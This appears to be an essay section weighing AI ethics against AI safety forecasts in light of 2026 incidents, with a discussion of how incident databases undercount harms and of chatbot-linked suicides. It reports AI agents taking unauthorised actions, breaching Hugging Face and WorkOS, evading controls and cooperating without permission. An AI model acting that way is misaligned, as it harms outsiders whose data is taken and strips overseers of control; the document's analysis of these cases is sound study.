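According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test that allowed it to use the internet. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) also names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) describes a fourth case at Anthropic, and Mission Local reports that Meta also disclosed unauthorised access. Mills (2026)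 reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

The problem has also spread beyond the large laboratories. In October an AI hacking tool that a security researcher was testing took customers' names, contact details and sales conversations from the American software company WorkOS. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS noticed five days after the first access, when the download had already finished. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said that the data had been deleted.

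The prediction that AI systems would act against their developers' wishes outside tests was **borne out** on a small scale in 2026. Bender and Hanna had dismissed machines "going rogue and destroying humanity" as a fantasy. Machines have since gone rogue in this limited sense, though they have not destroyed humanity.

The critics explain these events differently. In 2023 DAIR wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar argument when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had found the same problem. If so, one company's culture can hardly explain everything, though competition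 could push all of them to take similar risks. No court has yet tested Bonta's claims.

Outsiders also lack information they need about the breach. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated it, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity and that they agreed not to assess its safeguards. California's emergency office said the breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote that law and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that people had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right that the danger was real, but nothing disclosed in 2026 comes close to the "critical harm" that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

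### Why incident counts cannot settle it

The incident counts available in 2026 can't settle which side's predicted dangers appeared more often, because the totals depend on what counts as an incident. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, most with no known harm outside the companies. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's total for that summer could be one serious incident, 27, more than 80 or thousands, depending on the definition used.

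Public databases have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit news reports, which its editors group into incidents. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

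The OECD also uses software to classify incidents. Its machine-written entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the breach to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse" and lists the harm as economic and reputational. That phrase covers both a criminal misusing a model and a model escaping control, which AI safety researchers treat as separate dangers. On 20 July, the date of the entry, the public did not yet know which had happened.

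*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out six steps between a harm and a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and decide that it fits the database's definition. Some harms are lost at each step, and these losses compound. Suppose there are 1,000 chatbot scandals and 1,000 biased rejections, and a scandal has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step while a rejection has a 50 per cent chance. The database would contain about 531 scandals (1,000 × 0.9⁶) and 16 rejections (1,000 × 0.5⁶).

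The people a biased system rejects seldom learn that software was involved, so incident records miss much of what AI ethics researchers study. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which collected 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a reportable event. Incident records also miss cases of loss of control, since Anthropic found its cases only by searching its own logs and could have chosen not to disclose them.

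Reports also depend on what journalists find interesting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media and reflects reporting habits more than the true number of harms. Large companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of American-listed firms except Alphabet. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that some themes took a growing share of coverage while others faded, so a rising count may mean only that editors have become more interested.

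People sometimes wrongly blame AI for failures. In November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator, and the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the identified causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

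Even a perfect incident database would count a wrongful arrest and a leaked password as one incident each. It would also contain no extinctions, whether the chance of one this century were one in ten or one in a million. People can use incident counts to notice new kinds of harm, but not to rank present dangers against future ones.

### Deaths that neither side put at the centre

Some of the worst harms of these years appear in neither the pause letter nor the reply to it. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the lawsuit over his death and several other cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and OpenAI denied responsibility.

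Suicide usually has several causes, and a lawsuit's account of a death is an allegation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

The cases changed how companies and governments behaved. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta was pleased with OpenAI's response to the Raine case. He sued the company over Hugging Face 14 months later. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in 2026 for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

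The ethics side came closer to anticipating harm to lonely or suicidal chatbot users. DAIR had warned that language which makes AI seem human "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text, and leads them to trust it. The week DAIR published that warning, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. The safety side had studied a relevant cause, the tendency of models trained on people's approval to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for that fault in April 2025. But neither group had made lonely or suicidal users a priority in the public argument of 2023.

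### Present against future dangers

The harms to identifiable people fit the AI ethics researchers' account of the dangers better than the AI safety researchers' account, both at the end of 2025 and in 2026. People spent time in jail, found sexual images of themselves online or developed trauma from their work, all as the ethics researchers had described. The known victims of uncontrolled AI agents have mostly been companies that lost data and had to repair their systems.

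But the critics also called the safety side's dangers hypothetical. At the end of 2025 that description was **partly borne out**, because the evidence of disobedient AI systems came mainly from tests, although criminals and spies were already misusing AI. By late 2026 it was **not borne out**, except for the most extreme outcomes.

No incident so far confirms or refutes a forecast of extinction. The Hugging Face breach shows that AI agents can evade controls, cooperate without permission and harm outsiders while pursuing a trivial goal, but not that a more capable system would seek to disempower humanity or that people would be unable to stop it. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the warnings, because most of them were about systems more capable than any that existed by 2026.

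In September 2026 Amodei gave a new warning with an earlier date. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK. Because he was describing what such a swarm could do, he would not be proved wrong if no such attack happens by September 2027, but tests of the models available then might prove him wrong.
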